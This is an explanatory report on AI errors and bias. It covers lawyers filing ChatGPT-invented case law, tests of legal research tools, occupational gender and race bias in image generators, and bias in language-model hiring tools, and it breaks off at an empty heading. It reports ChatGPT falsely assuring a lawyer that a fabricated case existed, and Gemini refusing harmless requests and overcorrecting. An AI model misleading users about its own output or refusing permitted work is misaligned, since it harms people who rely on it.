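The invented decisions looked real at a glance. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" had a docket number, a page reference and the names of three real appeal judges. But the text begins as a claim over one man's death, turns into a claim by another man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. The page reference belongs to a different case, and several of the decisions it cites do not exist. Another invented decision, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as precedent.

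Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. In April the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written, although Schwartz had already searched for "Varghese" without finding it.

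Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. It is unclear when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that the answer had misled him, but his second said he had asked only after Castel raised the possibility of sanctions in May, and that the answer had confirmed his doubts. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. Either way, the answer was useless as a check because it came from the same model that had invented the case. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have looked up the page reference.

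In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the warnings, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

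### The growing list of cases

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had hoped that publicity about the case would make other lawyers careful, but later called this assumption naive. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. Willison reported that it contained 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that it contained 206 by 10 July, and the list itself showed 1,455 by 17 May 2026.

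The total reached 2,184 on 10 October 2026, with 1,492 cases in the United States and the rest in dozens of countries, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Among the US cases, Vaquill counted 885 (59%) involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, explains the large share of self-represented people by saying that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so they rely on free or cheap AI tools.

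Most entries do not involve heavy penalties. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the US lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The largest amount, $110,204, comes from an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. In Canada, the highest figure was $31,150 in June 2026, according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

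Some judges have imposed more than financial penalties. One in New York ended a case as a sanction and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for citing four invented cases, neglecting clients, and making other false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

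Models invent facts as well as law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Some users may not set out to use a chatbot. An English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that reportedly came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*.

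Judges have also issued faulty orders. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced orders containing errors such as quotations that did not appear in the sources. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, they said an intern had used ChatGPT for research in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for drafting in the other. Both said the drafts had skipped the usual review. Parties can check each other's filings before a judge rules, but they do not have the same chance to catch mistakes in an order before it takes effect.

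### What the list can and cannot show

A case reaches Charlotin's list only if somebody notices the false material, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. All three have probably become more likely since 2023, and far more people now use AI to write filings. The steep rise in cases therefore doesn't show that models have become less accurate or lawyers more careless. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate for lawyers or for people representing themselves. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found.

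The list may also include some cases where AI was not responsible. Charlotin normally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but makes some exceptions where AI use was only alleged. In 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries, the AI tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A Nebraska case shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI was responsible. In December 2026, the state's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief, but the lawyer denied using AI to write that section and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Another tracker listed the case as an AI incident anyway (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #22*, 2026).

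In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the page reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

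Even a low error rate adds up over a whole brief. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invented case with probability 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, where r is the error rate. This probability is 22% at the lowest rate Liu and colleagues measured and 74% at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to check. These figures cover only the most obvious errors, since a real case cited for something it does not say would pass the test.

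### How retrieval helps and how it fails

Sellers of legal research software offer retrieval as the main technical remedy. The software first searches a database of legal documents for text relevant to the user's question, often by turning the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for documents with similar lists. It then adds the text of the best matches to the model's prompt, along with the question. If the user asks when a little-known case was decided, the model can copy the date from the record instead of producing a likely one. The software can also link each citation to its source document, which it can't do for an invented case.

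But the search may fetch the wrong document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real opinion by a different judge. The researchers think the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. Similar wording is also a poor guide in law because a passage on the right subject may come from another state or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled.

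The model may also misrepresent the right document. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. Describing a case about the online game Second Life, it presented the defendant company's announcement as the court's view. Lexis+ AI described an older ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. The cited cases are all real, so a lawyer has to read the decisions to find these errors.

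### The Stanford test and newer ones

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three commercial tools against the promises their makers had made. LexisNexis, for example, had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". They assembled 202 questions, 40 of them copied from an existing legal benchmark and bar exam practice material, and registered them publicly before the test. The set consisted of 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts, and 22 built on a false premise.

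They graded the answers by hand. An accurate answer was correct and cited sources that supported it. A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A separate grader who had not seen the first grades re-marked 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
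|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI, the Westlaw tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it seldom gave a full answer. When it and the Westlaw tool did answer directly, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

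The researchers chose many questions to probe known weaknesses, so the percentages don't estimate how often a practising lawyer would have received a bad answer. The percentages also depend on a broad definition of hallucination. LexisNexis's promise could be true if it meant only that every link led to a real document, but a lawyer who relied on a false answer with real links would still be in trouble. The products have also changed since the test, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards.

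Newer tests differ too much from this one to show how far the tools have improved. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared several AI products with lawyers on 210 research questions. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%, so the combined score does not give a hallucination rate. The AI products, including a general-purpose one, scored higher than the lawyers overall, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports that the lawyers led by an average of nine percentage points on the more complex questions, and that several leading companies did not take part.

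Other evidence indicates that retrieval has not ended the problem. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a study of 221,000 web addresses that models gave as sources, which found that 3% to 13% were invented even with retrieval. Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 entries in Charlotin's list that involve US lawyers and name a product sold to lawyers. In one, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. In April 2026, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

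### What courts have tried

By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. Disclosure can help judges decide which filings to check more closely, but it does not identify false citations. It also works only if lawyers know they have used AI, and those who copy an answer from a search page may not realize they have.

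Other courts ask for certification, a signed statement that somebody has checked the citations. Florida's rules now require filings to include verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it. *Mata v. Avianca* gives some reason to doubt that certification works, because LoDuca had already declared under penalty of perjury that the filing was true. A specific rule may still remind honest but hurried lawyers to check their citations.

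It is hard to tell whether fines and suspensions deter lawyers. Liu and colleagues quote courts that raised their penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The rising number of cases seems to support the courts' view, but it might have risen faster without the penalties. Judges have fairly consistently rewarded honesty. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction. Another judge combined a $1,000 fine with a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

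All of these measures apply to the user. The company that built the model is not usually a party to the case, so the court has no occasion to order changes to the product. Complaints to data-protection authorities over false statements about people are a separate process. Adding retrieval or training the model to abstain changes the system itself, but both leave errors that someone has to find.

The duty to check citations is the most useful of the courts' remedies, and the oldest. US federal rules required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing long before ChatGPT existed, and the duty applies whichever tool produced the citation. Looking up each case would have caught all six decisions that ChatGPT invented for Schwartz. Catching a real case that the tool misdescribed takes longer, which reduces the time the tool saves.

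Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from court briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added false case summaries written by language models. They asked AI agents with access to legal databases to find the errors. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of them, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. In real briefs, where errors are presumably rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. The GPT-5 agent found only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

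Limited access to case law also makes citations harder to check. The US federal courts charge by the page for records, and commercial databases can cost up to $100 per search, according to Liu and colleagues. CourtListener, a free alternative run by a nonprofit, has gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models in their test, wrongly flagged 66% of the genuine citations that CourtListener lacked, and a person without a subscription could easily make the same mistake. In Canada, where the free database CanLII covers nearly all court judgments since 2001, one tribunal reasonably said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

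## Image generators and the people they show in each occupation

Bias in an image generator is visible only across many pictures, so researchers generate many from the same prompt, count the people in them, and compare the result with a reference. Much of the disagreement about bias amplification is about which reference to use.

### Measuring amplification

A widely used measure comes from research on software that labels photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on photographs that came with labels for the activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated how often the person was a woman:

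b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

Here c is the number of pictures with that combination of labels. In the training photographs, women were 66% of the people cooking. The model then labelled new photographs from the same collection, where the true share should have been about the same. It labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time, so the amplification was 18 percentage points.

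They averaged this difference over all activities to get one figure for the model:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ (b̃ − b*)

- b* is an activity's share in the training photographs, for whichever gender was the majority there.
- b̃ is the same gender's share in the model's labels.
- |O| is the number of activities.

Mean amplification was 5.0 points across 212 activities and 3.6 points in a second collection of 66 kinds of object, such as forks and keyboards. It was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities where one gender already had more than 70% of the training pictures. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but some changed a lot. "Serving", for example, went from 60% women to 88%.

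The model amplified bias because it predicted the activity and the person's gender together and used each as a clue to the other. If a photograph shows a stove and a blurred figure, "woman" is the more likely answer, because two thirds of the cooks in the training data were women. A model that predicts "woman" whenever the figure is unclear will label more than two thirds of cooks as women.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that adjusted the labels for a whole batch of photographs until as many activities as possible were within 5 points of their training share. On test photographs, this reduced amplification by 40.5% in the first collection and 47.5% in the second, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method is harder to apply to an image generator, which usually makes a few pictures at a time for people who never see each other's results.

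### Early studies of Stable Diffusion

When image generators became popular in 2022, researchers began comparing their output with the workforce. Many chose Stable Diffusion because anyone could download it and inspect its training data.

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, with prompts that began "a photo of the face of". They classed every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant in the pictures as a woman. They classed 99% of the software developers in the pictures as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States are white.

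They did this classification with CLIP, the component that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for each gender and race, using photographs of people who had stated their own, then matched each generated face to the nearest average. The results therefore show how the system groups faces, which may differ from how a person would group them.

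Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) avoided this problem for gender by having reporters look at every picture. Bloomberg generated 300 pictures for each of seven high-paying jobs, seven low-paying jobs and three categories related to crime, 5,100 in all. Women were about 3% of the judges in the pictures but 34% of US judges. For skin tone, software averaged the colour of each face and assigned it to one of six types on a scale that dermatologists use. About 70% of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, although 70% of US fast-food workers are white. Bloomberg acknowledged that skin tone is not the same as race, so this comparison is rougher than the one for gender.

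The fast-food result also does not fit the idea of amplification very well, because the pictures replaced the real majority with a different one instead of exaggerating it. Bianchi and colleagues found something similar for cooks and chefs. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. The researchers argue that the model associates whiteness with prestige. Ten occupations are too few to establish that association, but the pattern is hard to explain as a simple exaggeration of workforce figures.

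### The bias amplification paradox

A generator learns by fitting its training data, so it is puzzling that it should exaggerate what the data contain. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated this by comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures with the training pictures themselves. They used 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", with 500 generated pictures for each combination. Their measure for one occupation was:

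A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The result is positive if the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures are. The analysis excludes occupations where the majority gender differs between the two sets.

The average amplification was 12.57 points when measured against a random sample of training pictures whose captions named the occupation. But 59.5% of the captions mentioned gender, while the prompts never did. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Gender words appeared in the captions of 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt that just says "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions of pictures that mostly show men.

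For example, suppose a training set has 100 pictures of mechanics, and 70 of them show men. Half of the pictures have captions with no gender words, and 44 of those 50 (88%) show men. The other half have captions with gender words, such as "a female mechanic at work", and 26 of those 50 show men. When a user types only "mechanic", 95% of the generated pictures show men. The amplification is 25 points if this output is compared with all the training pictures (95 − 70), but 7 points if it is compared with only the pictures whose captions, like the prompt, have no gender words (95 − 88).

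Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in several ways, and the measured amplification fell each time:

| What they compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that named the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

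The last figure is so low partly because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions without gender words, it was 2.05 points.

The similarity between training captions and prompts mattered apart from gender words, because the same job title can mean different things. Training captions with "president" included the heads of companies and associations, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Small changes in wording also mattered, as "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Even after both corrections, the "portrait" prompt still showed 8.72 points of amplification, which the researchers could not explain.

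These results are good evidence that most of the measured amplification in this model came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. Someone who types "mechanic" still gets nearly all men, though, and ordinary users write short prompts much more often than detailed captions. The results also suggest that better captions might help more than changes to the network.

### Choosing a reference

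Researchers commonly compare a generator's output with three references. Comparing it with the training data shows whether the generator added bias of its own. Comparing it with the population, usually the workforce, shows whether the mix of people shown is realistic. Comparing it with equal shares for each group shows whether the generator favours one group, whatever the reason.

Comparing a generator's pictures with its training data, with the actual workforce, and with an equal split between men and women can easily give different results. For example, a generator might show women in 34% of its pictures of judges after training on pictures in which 20% of the judges were women. Its output would be less biased than its training data and would match the US workforce exactly, but it would still show men almost twice as often as women.

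Even the workforce figure depends on how an occupation is defined and which country is used. In US statistics, women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so the right figure for "cleaner" depends on which job the word is taken to mean. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used a combined figure of 46%. They used 48% for "scientist", a category that includes both physics (about 20% women) and psychology (about 75%). A generator used worldwide also has no obvious reason to match US figures.

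Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, shows how much the reference matters for commercial products. He works for Aymara, which makes the testing software he used. The software wrote 75 prompts, divided equally between male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed jobs, and each model made one picture per prompt. For the first two groups of jobs, he measured how far the output was from an even split relative to the workforce:

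amplification = [(p_M − 0.5) / (p_L − 0.5) − 1] × 100

p_M is the share of men in the pictures and p_L is their share in the workforce. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 96% of pictures of male-dominated jobs, where the US figure is 81%, so its amplification was 0.46/0.31 − 1, or about 48%. For female-dominated jobs it was about 40%, which gives an average of 44%. The formula is no use for mixed jobs because p_L − 0.5 is close to zero.

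| | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Men in mixed jobs | Men in all pictures | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 17% | 50% | 49% | – |
| Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 40% | 47% | +44% |
| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 16% | 88% | 67% | +26% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% | 73% | +20% |
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 38% | 44% | 49% | −59% |

Gen-4 looks balanced if we count all its pictures together, but it exaggerated job stereotypes more than any other model in the test. Recraft V3 has a lower amplification score, largely because the score excludes mixed jobs, for which the model showed men almost every time. Contreras ranks Amazon's Nova Canvas as the fairest because it came closest to equal shares. But in jobs dominated by one gender, it reflected the US workforce less accurately than Gen-4, missing the actual figures by about 19 points on average compared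 with 14. With only 25 pictures in each cell, differences of a few points mean little.

None of these references is right for every purpose. The images in a textbook about the labour market should probably match the workforce, but there is good reason for those on a children's careers poster not to. A developer looking for the source of a fault needs the training data, which most companies do not publish. A study that reports "amplification" without naming its reference therefore leaves out an essential part of the result.

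Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, collected people's judgements of bias in pictures from five generators and found that the established bias measures matched these judgements only partly.

### Have newer generators improved?

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They gave five open models 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and all 575 occupations in a US government list. About 2.3 million images remained after they removed those with no clear person or with both men and women. For most occupations, the models showed only or almost only men. Women made up about 96% of the people pictured in nursing jobs and about 1% of those pictured in construction jobs. The larger models were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

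Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 100 images per occupation from each model. The models showed too few women compared with the US workforce, by an average of 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in SD 3 Medium. The gap grew with each version until SD 3 Medium, which had the smallest. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

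The same study found men in 57.6% of the pictures of traditionally female jobs, which stereotype amplification would not predict. For example, women were only 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's pictures, compared with 92% in the US workforce. If this is right, the main fault is a general tendency to draw men. But that fits poorly with the results of Girrbach and colleagues, who found that the models they tested, including SD 3 Medium, showed women in about 90% of pictures of social-work and related jobs. Gupta and Brown found that only 55% of the social workers in SD 3 Medium's pictures were women.

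The results may differ because the studies identified gender differently, and their prompts also differed. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program trained mainly on real photographs, and checked only 50 of its labels by hand. They argue, reasonably, that labeling errors could not explain the overall majority of men (76.4%), but such errors could matter a good deal for jobs near an even split. Until someone runs both classifiers on the same pictures, the evidence for a strong male default in traditionally female jobs is weak.

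Other evidence does point to a male default in jobs that are not traditionally female. In Contreras' test, the 13 models together showed men in 68% of pictures of mixed jobs. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated pictures, Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the job title. In the US, most workers in seven of those 11 occupations are women.

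An image generator can also default to women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two commercial models, in the versions current in January 2026, with four prompts that named no occupation, such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed women in 93.7% of its 1,600 pictures, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 70.6%. Wording strongly affected the results from OpenAI's model, which showed men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone".

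Software classed about 96% of the people in both models' pictures as white. That is well above the white share of the US population, and most people in the world are not white, so the pictures represent neither population. The people were also nearly all young adults. This loss of variety in the output is called homogenization, and it would be a problem even if nobody had a stereotype about who counts as "a person".

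### Remedies

Developers can intervene before training, after training or when a user makes a request.

Developers can balance the data before training, for instance by adding pictures of male nurses or using some pictures more often than others. OpenAI filtered and rebalanced the training data for DALL·E 2. Bianchi and colleagues found that its pictures of people at work were fairly varied, but that other stereotypes remained. When they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the picture showed a visibly disabled woman listening to somebody else. Balancing only helps with the characteristics that developers choose to balance. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts that people type, which would reduce the mismatch they found between the two.

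After the initial training, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as pictures with equal numbers of male and female engineers. This changes the model's weights, so users don't have to do anything, but it can overcorrect. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports that many debiasing methods do this and then fail to draw the group that used to dominate. A useful test therefore includes explicit requests, such as "a male engineer", as well as neutral ones.

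The easiest way to change which people a generator shows is to rewrite the prompt. The product adds words to the user's request before the generator receives it, often without showing the user. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found that DALL·E 3 favoured women, and suggested that this was because OpenAI was changing the prompts.

Rewriting prompts to increase diversity easily overcorrects. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that asked for diversity. The share of women rose from 0% to 90% among software engineers drawn by Google's Imagen 4, and from 0% to 100% among chief executives drawn by Grok-2. Imagen 4's chief executives were all white with the ordinary prompts, and none were white with the diversity prompts. But with the open model FLUX.1-dev, the share of women among chief executives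 fell from 56% to 33%. Most of the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten pictures per job. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the generator makes each picture separately. An instruction to be diverse applies to every picture, and the generator has no record of the pictures it made for other users. If the instruction makes a woman the more probable choice in one picture, it does so in all of them. A product could instead pick a gender at random for each request and add "male" or "female" to the prompt. That would control the shares accurately, but the developer would have to decide what the shares should be, which again means choosing a reference. The product would also need to detect when the request already determined who should be in the picture.

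### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google's Gemini wrongly drew a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and it added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers, as MobileSyrup reported. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Similar complaints later influenced US policy on "ideological" bias in AI. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

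Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had wanted users around the world to see a range of people when they asked for images of football players, for example. But its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or both, so readers can't tell which remedy failed.

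Studies of Stable Diffusion show that the problem Google was trying to fix was real. Many different people could correctly illustrate "a football player", so the developer has to choose a distribution, but the historical record largely determines who should appear as "a German soldier in 1943". Google applied a remedy for the first kind of request to the second, and its correction for bias produced a hallucination, a plausible picture of something that did not happen.

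### Training on generated pictures

Generated pictures now end up on the web, where developers collect training data. Girrbach and colleagues note that developers also increasingly train other models on them deliberately. Bloomberg warned in 2023 that this could create a "snowball effect", with each generation of models more biased than the last.

The earlier example shows how this might happen. The original training pictures showed 70% men, and the generator's output showed 95%. If generated pictures make up half of the next training set, the share of men rises to 82.5%. But the effect depends on the captions. If the captions of all 100 generated pictures contain only the job title, these pictures join the 50 original ones whose captions had no gender words. Men appeared in 88% of those originals, and the additions raise the group's share of men to about 93%. The next model will draw on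 this group when a user types only the job title.

Variety can disappear even if a model doesn't amplify bias. Suppose 2% of the people in some job belong to a minority, and a perfectly accurate generator makes 100 pictures of people in that job to train the next model. The chance that none shows a member of the minority is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, a model trained only on those pictures would have no examples of the group to learn from, and neither would its successors. Over enough generations of models, small groups tend to vanish by chance.

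Experiments on language models have found this kind of loss. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on text from the previous one and found that rare content disappeared first. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models largely avoided the problem when developers kept the original data and added generated data to it. The web is closer to the second situation because old photographs stay online, but the share of generated pictures can still grow.

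There is less evidence that the loop has already made commercial image generators more biased. The uneven results from the four Stable Diffusion versions do not settle the question, because their developers changed the training data, the captions and the network design at the same time. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical generators on different proportions of generated pictures and compare the people they show in each job.

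## Language models in hiring, and how their bias passes to people

Stereotypes about who does which job have a more direct effect when a language model helps decide who gets an interview. Applicants use models to write their résumés, employers use them to score or rank applications, and a recruiter usually makes the choice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Researchers have tested each of the three steps separately.

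### Writing the résumé

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age, and asked for 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in all. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than those with male names.

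Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and that nine language models trained on internet text also linked women with youth. US census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce, so ChatGPT's résumés are biased by comparison. Whether the résumés amplify the bias in ChatGPT's training data is unknown, because OpenAI has not published those data.

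The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years that adds up to 1.2 points, which would matter only between close candidates. Young women scored higher than young men. Part of the difference may come from how the résumés were written rather than how they were scored, since the analysis held names and occupations constant but not the content of the résumés.

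### Ranking the applicants

Testing the scoring alone requires identical résumés under different names, a method economists have long used on employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A larger experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big US companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

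The best-known test of language models in hiring is a 2024 audit, which Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe for general readers in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. They used three models that measure how similar two texts are to rank résumés against a job description, then selected the top 10%. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

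These percentages measure how often the models favoured a group, but not by how much. The audit also found a bias that separate tests for race and gender would have missed. When the researchers compared Black women's names with Black men's, the models favoured the women's names 67% of the time and the men's 15%, according to TUN's *University of Washington Study Finds AI Bias in Hiring Processes*.

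*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a newer and larger audit, found very different results. It gave 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

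Only pairs with two different answers can show a bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, choosing the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results could be due to chance once we allow for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models in that test favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

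Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias in post-training and have since become better at correcting it. This would resemble the overcorrection in image generators, but the evidence is limited because the panel has only one model from 2023 and the researchers could not vary the post-training to test its effect.

The two audits probably disagree because they tested different kinds of models on different tasks. Chat models are trained extensively on how to answer people, which may teach them to avoid obvious discrimination. A model that only measures similarity between texts may get little of this training. Ranking can also magnify a small bias. If hundreds of résumés have nearly the same score, a tiny penalty for a name can move an applicant out of the top 10%. An employer therefore can't assume that a ranking tool is fair because a chatbot passed a yes-or-no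 test.

The wording of a job advertisement can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated their interest in a job while playing job seekers of different races and genders. When the advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, the models gave their lowest ratings, about 6.8 out of 10, when playing Black job seekers. Gender made almost no difference. An audit that uses only one style of advertisement could miss this effect.

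### Reading the recommendations

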